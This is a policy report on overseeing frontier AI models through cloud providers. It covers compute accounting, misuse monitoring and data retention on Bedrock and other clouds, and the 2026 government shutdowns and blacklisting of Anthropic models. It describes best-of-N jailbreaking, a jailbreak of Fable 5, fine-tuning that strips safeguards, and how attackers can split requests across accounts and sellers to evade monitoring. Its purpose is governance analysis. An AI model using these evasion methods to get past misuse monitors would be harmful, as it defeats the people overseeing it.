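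Independent audits are another way to check how much capacity each provider has supplied. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rated such audits moderately effective and relatively invasive for enforcing export controls. Nobody yet uses audits this way. Avellar and Grunewald argue that a check can be worthwhile even if some people evade it, as long as it makes evasion more expensive.

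An exclusive supplier would not need to combine its records with anyone else's, because it would already have the total. When only a few companies can supply enough chips for a frontier model, a regulator has only a few sets of records to collect, whether or not any contract is exclusive.

### Running a model is not like training one

Compute accounting is better suited to monitoring a model's training than its use. Training is one very large job with a beginning and an end, while a model in use answers many small requests, and a harmful answer may take no more computing than a harmless one. Egan and Heim excluded model use from their proposal, but Heim and colleagues included it, arguing that the amount of computing indicates how many copies of a model are running and how fast.

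The legal thresholds count only training compute, so they increasingly miss improvements that developers and users get by using more computing for each answer. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Qwen3-4B, a small model that performed on par with larger ones such as OpenAI's o3-mini when researchers used more computing per answer. That improvement would have been hard to predict from a record of training compute.

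In September, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) applied the April study's rating method to 20 ways of overseeing models in use, with mixed results. The measures in the two studies are similar but not identical.

| Measure | Training a model | Running a model |
|---|---|---|
| Usage records | Available now | Available now |
| Customer identity | Near-term | Available now, but less thorough than full KYC |
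| Power monitoring | Available now for rough detection | Speculative |
| Proof from secure chips | Needs research | Near-term |
| Cutting off access | Available now | Available now |

Fifteen of the 20 measures for running models already had some commercial basis, so oversight is not weaker in every respect. But in the September study, "available" means only that a major company already sells the underlying technology, and a regulator may not be able to rely on it. Most of these measures also depend on the company that receives customers' requests. That company can count the text going in and out and may be able to monitor its content. A host that only rents machines to a developer may have none of this information.

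Many of the measures fail when the model's operator does not cooperate. Ansari rated 17 of the 20 as inadequate against a state that runs a model on its own infrastructure, and the other three as only partly effective. These are one researcher's judgements, although a second person independently rated seven of the measures and gave five of them the same readiness rating.

### Machines and models outside the cloud

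Billing records don't cover a developer that trains on its own machines, as Google does with Gemini. Heim and colleagues' rules would apply there too, but the company would be reporting on its own conduct. The researchers therefore suggest inspections, rewards or protection for whistleblowers, and possibly licences for large data centres. A register of advanced chips could help inspectors find undeclared machines.

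Separate companies may have a similar conflict of interest. Heim and colleagues warned that a cloud provider with close financial ties to a developer has an unusually strong incentive to help it file false reports, because both gain from rapid progress. They would consider using competition law to limit such partnerships. An exclusive host that has also invested in a developer may therefore have the most complete records of the developer's work, but also the strongest reason not to disclose them.

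A cloud provider may notice the training run that produces an open-weight model, but not what people later do with the published weights on their own machines. For example, they can train the model further on a narrow task, which can remove its safeguards. According to research that Ansari cites, such training typically takes less than 1% of the original computing, so it would rarely come near a computing threshold.

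Heim and colleagues accept that cloud oversight cannot deal with all of this and present it as a complement to other rules. It would still apply to people who need to rent many chips to run an open-weight model at scale. Goemans and colleagues likewise include governance through the cloud among several measures that could supplement checks on the model itself.

### Customers' privacy

More detailed monitoring would give a regulator more information, but it would also expose customers' trade secrets and perhaps their users' data. Even records of power use and network traffic can reveal something about a customer's work. Governments might also use the monitoring system for other purposes. Heim and colleagues note that in 2022 the United States used its foreign intelligence powers to order Microsoft to provide access to at least 42,000 accounts.

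They answer that the scheme would apply only to a small number of large companies, and that privacy law generally protects information about people more strictly than information about companies. The provider could also keep its measurements private and contact the regulator only when it had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. That would protect customers better than sending everything to the government, but the regulator would then depend on the provider to recognise and report violations, even by its largest customers.

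## Who watches how a model is used when another company's cloud sells it?

The company that receives a customer's requests is in the best position to notice misuse. In a cloud marketplace, that is usually the cloud provider, not the model's developer. By late 2026, Anthropic monitored most customers who bought its strongest models directly, while Amazon monitored most of those who used the same models through Amazon Bedrock, its marketplace for AI models. Anthropic could require Amazon to follow the same basic rule, but it did not receive the prompts that Amazon kept.

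### One request, two routes

Suppose a bank wants to use Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, to look for security flaws in its payment software. The bank can send its request to Anthropic's API or to Bedrock. On either route, an automatic filter first checks the request, and an older model answers if the filter flags it as harmful. The prompt and the answer then go to different companies, unless the bank has an exemption.

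| Question | Anthropic's own API | Amazon Bedrock |
|---|---|---|
| Who keeps the prompt and the answer? | Anthropic, for 30 days | AWS, for up to 30 days |
| Who searches for misuse across many requests? | Anthropic | AWS |
| Who can read flagged material? | A few reviewers whom Anthropic approves | AWS staff |
| Who can suspend the bank's account? | Anthropic | AWS |

According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, its employees cannot normally read these conversations. If the software flags something, an approved reviewer can open it, and the access is recorded in a log that reviewers cannot alter. AWS's documents are less consistent about when people can review traffic. *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* mentions human review only for flagged traffic, but *Data retention* allows it "on any request".

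Bedrock rejects requests to Fable 5 unless the customer has changed a setting to let AWS keep and review its data. The bank's security team can therefore block the model throughout the company by forbidding that change. If AWS suspects misuse, it may email the bank to ask for an explanation. It can suspend the bank's access to one model or to all of Bedrock if the bank has broken the rules or does not reply.

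Anthropic has more power over whether Bedrock offers the model than over how a single customer uses it. In June it asked AWS to withdraw Fable 5 from everyone to comply with a government order, and AWS did. But Anthropic would probably need AWS's help to find one Bedrock customer who was misusing the model.

Amazon also sells Claude through Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic handles the retained data as it does on its own API. Two customers who both buy Claude from Amazon could therefore have different companies monitoring them.

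### How the rules for Fable 5 changed

Before June 2026, Bedrock did not store customers' prompts or share them with the companies that made the models, as AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* explained. Those companies could not access the accounts where AWS ran their models. AWS checked for abuse automatically, but its staff could not read prompts or answers. This guarantee helped Bedrock pass customers' legal and security reviews, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic*.

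On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and is available only to vetted customers. Anthropic designated both "Covered Models", its term for models whose capabilities call for extra safeguards, and required data to be retained for 30 days on every platform. It argued that some attacks can be detected only by looking across many requests. In "best-of-N" jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one will work.

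Bedrock customers could use the new models only if they agreed to share their data with Anthropic. In its launch post, AWS warned them that "your data will leave AWS's data and security boundary", but Anthropic wrote on its help page that data from Bedrock would stay with AWS. The security researcher Chris Farris pointed out this contradiction in a critique for Securosis and suggested that both statements could be true if the data stayed on Amazon's machines and Anthropic's software and reviewers read it there.

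Regulated customers objected immediately. Anthropic would become another company handling their data, so they would have to amend contracts and reconsider their legal basis for using the models. Some healthcare organisations had the agreement they needed with AWS to process patients' data, but not with Anthropic. One German user said on Reddit that the rule would be "a deal breaker", InfoQ reported. Microsoft restricted its own employees' use of the models, according to *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026). The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because it didn't want to expose its private questions.

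By 1 September, when Fable 5.1 came out, AWS had switched from sharing customers' prompts and answers with Anthropic to review by its own staff. It told customers that the new model did not require sharing and that their data would stay within AWS's boundary. The old sharing setting still exists but no longer sends anything to Anthropic. This restored much of Bedrock's earlier separation between customers and model makers, although AWS now kept the data and its employees could read some of it.

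### Moving the records to the customer

Anthropic announced a further change on the same day. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system (EFS) that lets eligible businesses keep their prompts and answers in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys. Software analyses recent traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop biological weapons or the use of stolen passwords. It sends any alerts to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to review them.

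The customer's security team must investigate these alerts, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* noted. This may suit a large bank, whose staff already have permission to see sensitive records and may recognise a false alarm faster than an outsider would. A company with few security staff could find it harder.

EFS was not ready in September, so Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention in the meantime. On Bedrock, this exemption covers internal use and lasts until 31 December 2026. The filter still checks each request, but there are no stored conversations to search for patterns across requests. By Anthropic's own reasoning, it could not have seen some attacks made through these accounts.

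Competition may have contributed to this concession. In August, OpenAI had promised approved business customers zero data retention for its strongest models. In a risk report that month, Anthropic acknowledged that its own rule could hurt its business if rivals did not adopt a similar one. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* reported that many businesses had declined to use Fable 5.

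*Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that EFS entered public beta in late November on Anthropic's own platform, both of Amazon's services for Claude, and Google Cloud. Support for Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's marketplace for AI models, was still to come. On Bedrock and Google's service, the cloud provider runs the detection software and all the data stays in its environment. Customers without an exemption must still accept 30-day retention, which on Bedrock also covers the newer Fable 5.2.

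On 2 December, Amazon announced that customers could also run Claude in their own data centres through a service called AWS AI Factories (*AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations*, 2026). Monitoring there may depend more on the customer's cooperation, because the model and its traffic are on the customer's premises.

### Who monitors OpenAI's customers?

Microsoft had a similar arrangement for OpenAI's models on Azure before those models reached other clouds. In 2025, Microsoft's rules allowed it to keep prompts and answers for up to 30 days to investigate abuse, and its employees could review flagged material. OpenAI did not have access to this data. Customers with sensitive work could apply for an exemption from storage and human review.

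AWS now monitors OpenAI's customers on Bedrock, but it keeps less of their data than it keeps for Fable 5. It stores only traffic its filter flags, keeps it for up to 30 days, and examines it with automated tools. Eligible customers can ask AWS to store nothing. AWS exempts several of OpenAI's open-weight models from this retention rule.

Keeping only flagged traffic protects customers' privacy better, but it may miss an attack made up of requests that each look harmless. If the filter doesn't flag the first nine steps of a ten-step attack, AWS will have no record of them when it sees the tenth. Under the default Fable rule, AWS could go back and read all ten.

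It is less clear who will monitor OpenAI's customers on Google Cloud, where the models entered a private preview in October. Google runs the safeguards for Claude on its own service, so it may well do the same for OpenAI's models.

For customers who buy directly, OpenAI has been testing a system called Private Safety Processing. Customers can keep their data on their own infrastructure or let OpenAI store it, encrypted with the customer's keys. The system looks for patterns across requests and sends OpenAI a narrow safety signal, but not the prompts or answers, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI planned a broader release for September.

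The main difference from EFS is who receives the warning. If a thief has stolen an employee's password, the customer is the right one to alert, because it can cancel the password and find out what the thief did. If the customer itself is planning an attack, an alert would only tell it that the software had detected the plan. Alerting OpenAI, the developer, would give it a chance to intervene. Anthropic still has some information in such cases, because even under ordinary zero-retention agreements it keeps the results of its safety filters to enforce its usage policy.

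### A full view or a common rule?

A company that received all of a model's traffic could detect some misuse that separate sellers would miss. Suppose an attacker opens ten accounts at each of three sellers and sends ten variations of a forbidden prompt from each account, 300 in total. A seller that compares its own accounts could find 100 of them, but only someone who could compare accounts across all three sellers could find all 300. A hundred might be enough for the seller to notice the attack, though a patient attacker could use more accounts and send fewer requests from each.

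Attackers spread their work over many sessions. Pogorelec describes an operation targeting roughly 50 organisations, taken from Anthropic's September threat report. An AI agent delegated parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen passwords from one session to the next. Someone who saw only one session might have missed the larger operation. This is strong evidence for linking sessions but weaker evidence for having only one seller, because even with several sellers, one that links its own sessions could catch an attacker who stays with it.

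A developer can also require every cloud to monitor its customers. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says that these policies "follow the model", including onto other companies' clouds. AWS says that some developers make human review a condition of offering their models, and Bedrock rejects requests from customers who have not agreed to it. Anthropic therefore did not need an exclusive seller to extend its basic rule to several clouds.

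Even under a common rule, no one sees all of a model's use. AWS and Anthropic can both keep prompts for 30 days and still miss an attacker who splits requests between them. Anthropic also depends on the quality of AWS's reviews. It can require them, but without the prompts it would struggle to tell whether Amazon's reviewers had missed something.

EFS may divide the evidence further. An attacker who stole passwords from ten companies would leave traces in ten separate stores, each controlled by a different customer. Anthropic designed the system to connect activity across accounts, but it is unclear whether the system can connect different customers' accounts.

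The June rules came closest to combining the two approaches. If AWS's description was accurate, Anthropic was to receive prompts from Bedrock as well as from its own customers. It could have searched all of Fable 5's traffic without an exclusive contract if every cloud had made the same arrangement. The main obstacle was that customers were unwilling to let the developer have their data.

An exclusive host would not necessarily have solved this problem. When Azure was the only cloud for OpenAI's API, OpenAI and Microsoft still sold the models separately. Microsoft kept its customers' prompts from OpenAI, so the two companies monitored different customers on the same cloud. To see how all customers used the models, they would have had to share data or sell through a single service.

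### The privacy objection

Farris argued that Bedrock's value came from being a neutral intermediary between customers and model makers. Once a model maker can read a customer's prompts, the customer has to trust another company with its trade secrets and its clients' data. He also worried about the CLOUD Act, which lets US authorities demand data from American companies even when it is stored abroad. Bedrock customers were already exposed to such demands through Amazon, which is also American, but Anthropic's access would have given the authorities a second company from which to demand data.

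Anthropic replied that it needed the data to detect misuse, would normally delete it after 30 days and would not train models on it without permission. It acknowledged that many regulated businesses still could not accept these terms. EFS addresses much of their objection by letting these businesses hold the records and choose who reads them. Wells Fargo, one of the banks that helped design EFS, said it would let the bank keep custody of its data while Anthropic ran the misuse detection.

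*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* also objects that misuse-detection software has to decrypt and read conversations, even if no employee can, so customers must trust the software and whoever controls its rules. When the article appeared in early September, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had published an independent audit of its system or the exact criteria for calling something unsafe.

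Stored conversations can also become evidence. In *The New York Times'* copyright case against OpenAI, a court ordered the company to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said the order did not affect zero-retention customers because it had never kept their data. EFS would leave a copy in the customer's storage, and it is unclear whether a court could obtain that copy in a case against Anthropic. Customers can avoid this risk by keeping no records, but then the software cannot search earlier conversations for signs of an attack.

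## Who has cut off a frontier model, or threatened to?

On 12 June 2026, an order from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for all customers worldwide. Earlier that year, the Pentagon had blacklisted the company, and Elon Musk had said that SpaceX could take back the machines it leases to Anthropic. In September 2025, Microsoft had cut off some of its cloud services to an Israeli military unit. No exclusive contract determined who could stop what in any of these cases.

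### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. On Thursday night, Amazon called administration officials to share a report by its researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies also called. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m. they gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, an Anthropic source told Axios. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users lost Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

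Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. This covered people in allied countries, foreigners in the United States without permanent residence, and Anthropic's foreign staff. The company could have kept serving Americans, but it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone and left its other models running.

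A developer that had checked its customers' identities in advance might have kept some of them connected. But many businesses had built the models into their own tools through the API, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig pointed out in a guide for affected companies, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic might know that a customer was an American bank but not that one of the bank's Canadian employees was using the model.

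### What Amazon, Google and Microsoft did

Lutnick addressed his letter to Anthropic, and Anthropic passed the instruction on to its hosts. At 9:26 p.m. Washington time, AWS announced that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions", according to a copy of the notice in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). The coding service GitHub (2026), which Microsoft owns, suspended Fable 5 the same day, citing Anthropic's announcement. Google Cloud evidently lost the model too, because Anthropic later promised to restore it there.

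Amazon thus gave the government information that helped prompt its order, then followed Anthropic's instructions as a host of the model. Amazon could probably have stopped selling Fable 5 on Bedrock by itself, but that would have left the model available from Anthropic and the other clouds, which the order to Anthropic also covered.

Amazon's motives are unclear because it invests in Anthropic, resells its models and competes with it. A spokesperson said only that governments often ask for the company's advice on security risks. Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak by prompting the model, as any skilled customer could have done, so the discovery did not depend on Amazon hosting it.

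Amazon's access to senior officials may have mattered more. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the findings to the Treasury Secretary, according to Rasser (2026) in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. Rasser objects that a competitor's private report led to a worldwide shutdown with no independent validation and no public written record. He prefers a set process with milder remedies, such as a software fix and extra monitoring for a narrow jailbreak.

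### Is using a model an export?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce office that runs export controls, can privately tell a single company that it needs a licence, effective immediately. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds in Lutnick's letter. One allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other concerns items that might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide.

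It was also doubtful that Anthropic was exporting anything. US rules treat giving controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But Fable 5's users receive only its answers, not its weights or code. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to let BIS control such access.

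Commerce could reply that access alone can leak technology. A rival can distill a model by asking it a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds with a comparison to ordinary software. A skilled programmer can sometimes work out a program's source code from the version that computers run, but the rules still let companies give that version to foreigners inside the United States. The essay therefore calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat a model's answers as a release of the model's technology.

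In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) considered the legal basis more plausible. He suggested that answers that help someone carry out a cyberattack might themselves count as controlled technology. This would support a rule against dangerous answers, but would support a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not stop them. The legal case therefore depended partly on how serious Amazon's jailbreak was.

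### How strong was the evidence?

Anthropic had received only verbal evidence from the government when it shut the models off. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model.

Anthropic described a much smaller problem in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic gave other models the same tasks, many weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same code, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

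Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, also thought the government had overreacted, but she had received Amazon's report from Anthropic. Still, Anthropic named the models it tested and described what they could do, while the public accounts of the government's case are much vaguer, so the jailbreak was probably minor.

The government may have worried more about what someone else might find next, since a small gap in a model's filters matters more when the model is more capable. An official told Axios that no other model was as dangerous as Mythos. Anthropic had encouraged this view by calling Mythos too dangerous to release broadly. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, who argued that Anthropic had written the government's legal case for it.

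In July, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to, as S&P Global (2026) reported. He denied that the order was based on a phone call. He said the government had made its own assessment, and he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that Fable 5's safeguards were extraordinarily strong, both before and after the company improved them. If so, the government's own testers rated the safeguards more highly than the order implied.

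### How the models came back

Mythos 5 returned first, although it had fewer safeguards. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use it again on 26 June, after Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown and other executives had met senior officials. These partners were government-approved cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could use the model too. Fable 5 was meant for the general public, so the government could not approve its users one by one.

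On 30 June, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for both models. According to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for and fix security problems, report malicious use to the government, and help write standards for later models. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but the filter also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models and computing power for testing them.

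Fable 5 came back for users worldwide on 1 July. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) reported that a developer found it working on Bedrock that day. Anthropic announced no system for checking users' nationality, and Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was unclear how the company had dealt with the government's concern about foreign access. Officials probably wanted the recall because of the jailbreak and used foreign access as the legal grounds for it.

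Customers had little chance to challenge the order. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn it. Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. The court therefore did not decide whether Commerce could treat access to a model as an export.

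The government could use the same threat against other developers. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had tools to limit a model's distribution if they did not follow the administration's voluntary process for testing models before release. OpenAI had already limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers in late June, after a government request.

### The Pentagon's ban on dealing with Anthropic

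The US military had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024 under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department, which now calls itself the Department of War, to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept the new terms. If it refused, he would name it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

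Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its technology and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

Read literally, this ban covered Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all sell cloud computing to the military. They would have had to choose between their military contracts and their business with Anthropic, which included renting it computers and selling Claude. Losing the Pentagon as a customer would have reduced Anthropic's revenue, but losing all three clouds could have stopped most of its work. Hegseth had not, however, ordered anyone to switch off a data centre.

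The formal notice, which Anthropic received on 4 March, was much narrower.

| | Hegseth's announcement, 27 February | Formal notice, 4 March |
|---|---|---|
| Who must avoid Anthropic? | Every company that does business with the military | Those supplying the military's national security systems |
| For what work? | All commercial activity | Work on those systems |
| Could a cloud rent computers to Anthropic? | No | Yes |
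| Could a cloud sell Claude to an ordinary business? | No | Yes |

The notice relied on section 3252, a law that lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems if an adversary might sabotage them. The law gives him no power over contractors' unrelated business. Government lawyers conceded this in court, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), but Hegseth never withdrew the wider ban. The court noted that the Pentagon could have enforced the ban quietly by denying new contracts to companies that ignored it.

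In early March, Microsoft, Google and Amazon said they would keep offering Claude for work unconnected with the Pentagon. They had a lot of business to lose by dropping Anthropic, and the narrower notice gave them a legal reason to continue. Some smaller companies were more cautious. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns about the designation. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency.

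Civilian agencies moved even faster. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude on the day of Trump's post, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. These agencies did not need a cloud provider's help because any customer can stop using a model.

### Could Anthropic have switched off the military's Claude?

Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic, justified the designation in a four-page memo. He warned that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation.

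The California court found no evidence that Anthropic could do this. Once Anthropic delivers a model to the Pentagon or one of its contractors, the company cannot read the military's prompts, change the model or shut it down. An update requires a new model, which the Pentagon and the cloud providers test before anyone uses it. Anthropic therefore had no technical means to enforce the contract's ban on mass surveillance.

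The government's lawyers later stopped relying on the claim that Anthropic had a back door. They argued instead that the company might secretly alter a model before delivering it. The court replied that many suppliers of military software could do the same, and that the Pentagon had singled out Anthropic because of its public criticism.

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours in June because customers reached it through services that followed the company's instructions. It had no such control over Claude on the military's systems. It could refuse to supply newer models, but the ones already there would keep running.

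### Two courts and two laws

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company had to sue in two courts.

In California, the judge blocked the wider ban and the section 3252 designation on 26 March, 27 days after Hegseth's announcement. On 27 August she ruled both unlawful, finding that the government had punished Anthropic for protected speech and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also questioned whether officials really saw the company as a saboteur, because Hegseth had considered treating it as essential to national security and Michael had continued to negotiate after the formal designation. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

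Anthropic lost in the other court, the federal appeals court in Washington. The Pentagon had also designated the company a supply-chain risk under section 4713, part of a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. The court refused to suspend that designation in April, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reported. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that using Claude in its systems posed a national-security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

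The two courts assessed the risk very differently, but both rulings can stand because they concern different laws. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them, but the California court rejected the ban on all other dealings. Anthropic was considering further review after its September defeat, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The government had also appealed the March injunction, and both sides had agreed to pause that appeal until the Washington court ruled.

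### Musk's condition and SpaceX's contract

Musk threatened to take back the machines Anthropic rents from SpaceX if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity, but SpaceX's written right to end the deal requires 90 days' notice. If SpaceX gave notice over a dangerous model, Anthropic could keep using the machines for three more months and would owe about $3.75 billion in rent at the spring 2026 rate.

Musk also described the lease as lasting only six months, according to The Standard, whereas Anthropic's deals with SpaceX run through 2029. Either side can leave on 90 days' notice, so the contract guarantees little beyond the next three months, whatever its end date.

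Any separate right to take back the machines over harm to humanity would matter only if SpaceX could use it faster. If SpaceX cut Anthropic off without notice, Anthropic could presumably sue for breach of contract. The court would then decide what the contract allowed, which might have little to do with whether the model was dangerous.

Three months is also a short time for Anthropic to replace a site as large as Colossus 1 when computing is scarce. SpaceX could therefore use the ordinary exit clause to pressure Anthropic without accusing it of harming anyone. So far, SpaceX has instead signed much larger deals with Anthropic.

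### Microsoft and Israel's Unit 8200

In August 2025, The Guardian and two partner outlets reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft's terms prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. The company opened a review with an outside law firm, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that Microsoft had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services.

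This restriction applied to one customer and did not cut off any model for anyone else. Microsoft continued to provide other services to Israel, including cybersecurity. Microsoft imposed the restriction under its own terms, without a government order, about seven weeks after the first report.

Microsoft said it had not looked at the unit's stored content. It relied on its own business records and messages, which supported parts of The Guardian's reporting, such as the unit's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Smith acknowledged that the newspaper's sources had information Microsoft could not get because of its privacy commitments.

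The Guardian also reported that the unit had moved the recordings out of Microsoft's Dutch data centre soon after the August article and planned to transfer them to AWS. If so, the surveillance may have continued after Microsoft ended its own part in it. The people whose calls the unit recorded had no formal role in Microsoft's review.

### Who held the switch?

| Case | Lever | Who carried it out | How long it lasted | Review | Who could stop what |
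|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Export licence requirement | Anthropic, then its hosts | 18 days for Fable 5; some Mythos 5 users returned sooner | Talks with officials; a customer's lawsuit that ended without a ruling | Commerce, acting through Anthropic, could stop both models everywhere |
| Pentagon blacklist, from February 2026 | Ban on contractors' dealings; exclusion from military systems | Federal agencies and some contractors | 27 days until a court blocked the wider ban; the exclusion survived the September ruling | Cases in two federal courts | The Pentagon could stop its own use |
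| Musk's statement, 2026 | Threat to take back leased machines | Nobody | SpaceX has not acted on it | Probably a contract claim | SpaceX could stop work at its own sites |
| Unit 8200, September 2025 | The provider's terms of use | Microsoft | No announced end date | Microsoft's own review | Microsoft could stop its own services |

The June shutdown is the only one of these cases in which a model became unavailable everywhere. Several clouds were selling it at the time, but this did not protect customers, because every cloud depended on Anthropic and Anthropic obeyed the order. If AWS had been the only host, Anthropic would have had fewer companies to contact, but customers would still have lost access.

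Before the order, Amazon could not remove Fable 5 from the market unless Anthropic or the government acted. If Amazon had been the exclusive host, with every copy running on its machines, it could have stopped the model without persuading either of them. That power might help in a real emergency, but in this case it would have let an investor and competitor shut down a model over what was probably a minor flaw.

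Exclusivity would also have made the two suppliers' actions more serious, because their customers would have had no alternative. As it was, Unit 8200 could take its data elsewhere, and Anthropic could keep Claude running without SpaceX.

Hegseth's wider ban was dangerous because, although Anthropic already used several clouds, the largest ones all sold computing to the military. SpaceX, which became a major supplier later in the year, is also a military contractor. Renting from several companies protects Anthropic in a dispute with any one of them, but not in a dispute with the military, a customer they all want to keep.

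## Is a model on one cloud easier to oversee, and at what cost?

A model that runs on one cloud is probably easier to inspect and stop, because the authorities have to deal with only one host. But one outage, attack or bad decision at that host can cut off everyone who uses the model. Adding hosts reduces this risk only if the others can keep working when one fails.

### The case for one host

An exclusive host already holds the full record of a model's computing, so nobody has to reconcile logs from companies that measure chips, jobs and customers in different ways. It also controls the machines, so an inspector who finds a violation knows which company to order to act. If the host refuses to run the developer's work, the developer must break the contract to move that work to a competitor.

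A model on one cloud is also simpler to secure, because every extra host adds staff, buildings and software through which a thief could reach the weights. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) sets out safeguards for the hardware, the model and the software around it. Microsoft can combine these safeguards because it runs the infrastructure itself. For high-risk models, they include encrypting the weights and limiting access mainly to core research, safety and security teams.

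A developer with four hosts has to trust four such systems. Suppose, for illustration, that each host has a 2% chance of having the weights stolen in a given year. If those risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft across four hosts is about 7.8%, and a single theft is enough to expose the model. A single host may still keep copies in many data centres, so the benefit comes from having fewer organisations to guard the weights.

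Oversight through cloud providers could also work with several hosts under the same rules, although a single host would make it simpler to run. Heim and colleagues want many countries to adopt their scheme so that developers cannot escape it by moving their work abroad.

### Stopping a model and keeping it available

Adding hosts can make a developer's model less likely to go offline but harder for a regulator to stop. For example, suppose a regulator orders every host to stop a model, and each host does so in time with probability 0.95. Suppose also that each host is down 1% of the time, and that the hosts succeed or fail independently. With *n* hosts, the chance that all stop the model in time is 0.95^n, and the chance that all are down at once is 0.01^n.

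| Illustrative result | 1 host | 2 hosts | 4 hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every host stops the model in time | 95% | 90% | 81% |
| Every host is down at once | 1%, or 3.7 days a year | 0.01%, or 53 minutes a year | 0.000001%, or 0.3 seconds a year |
| At least one host is down | 1% | 2% | 3.9% |

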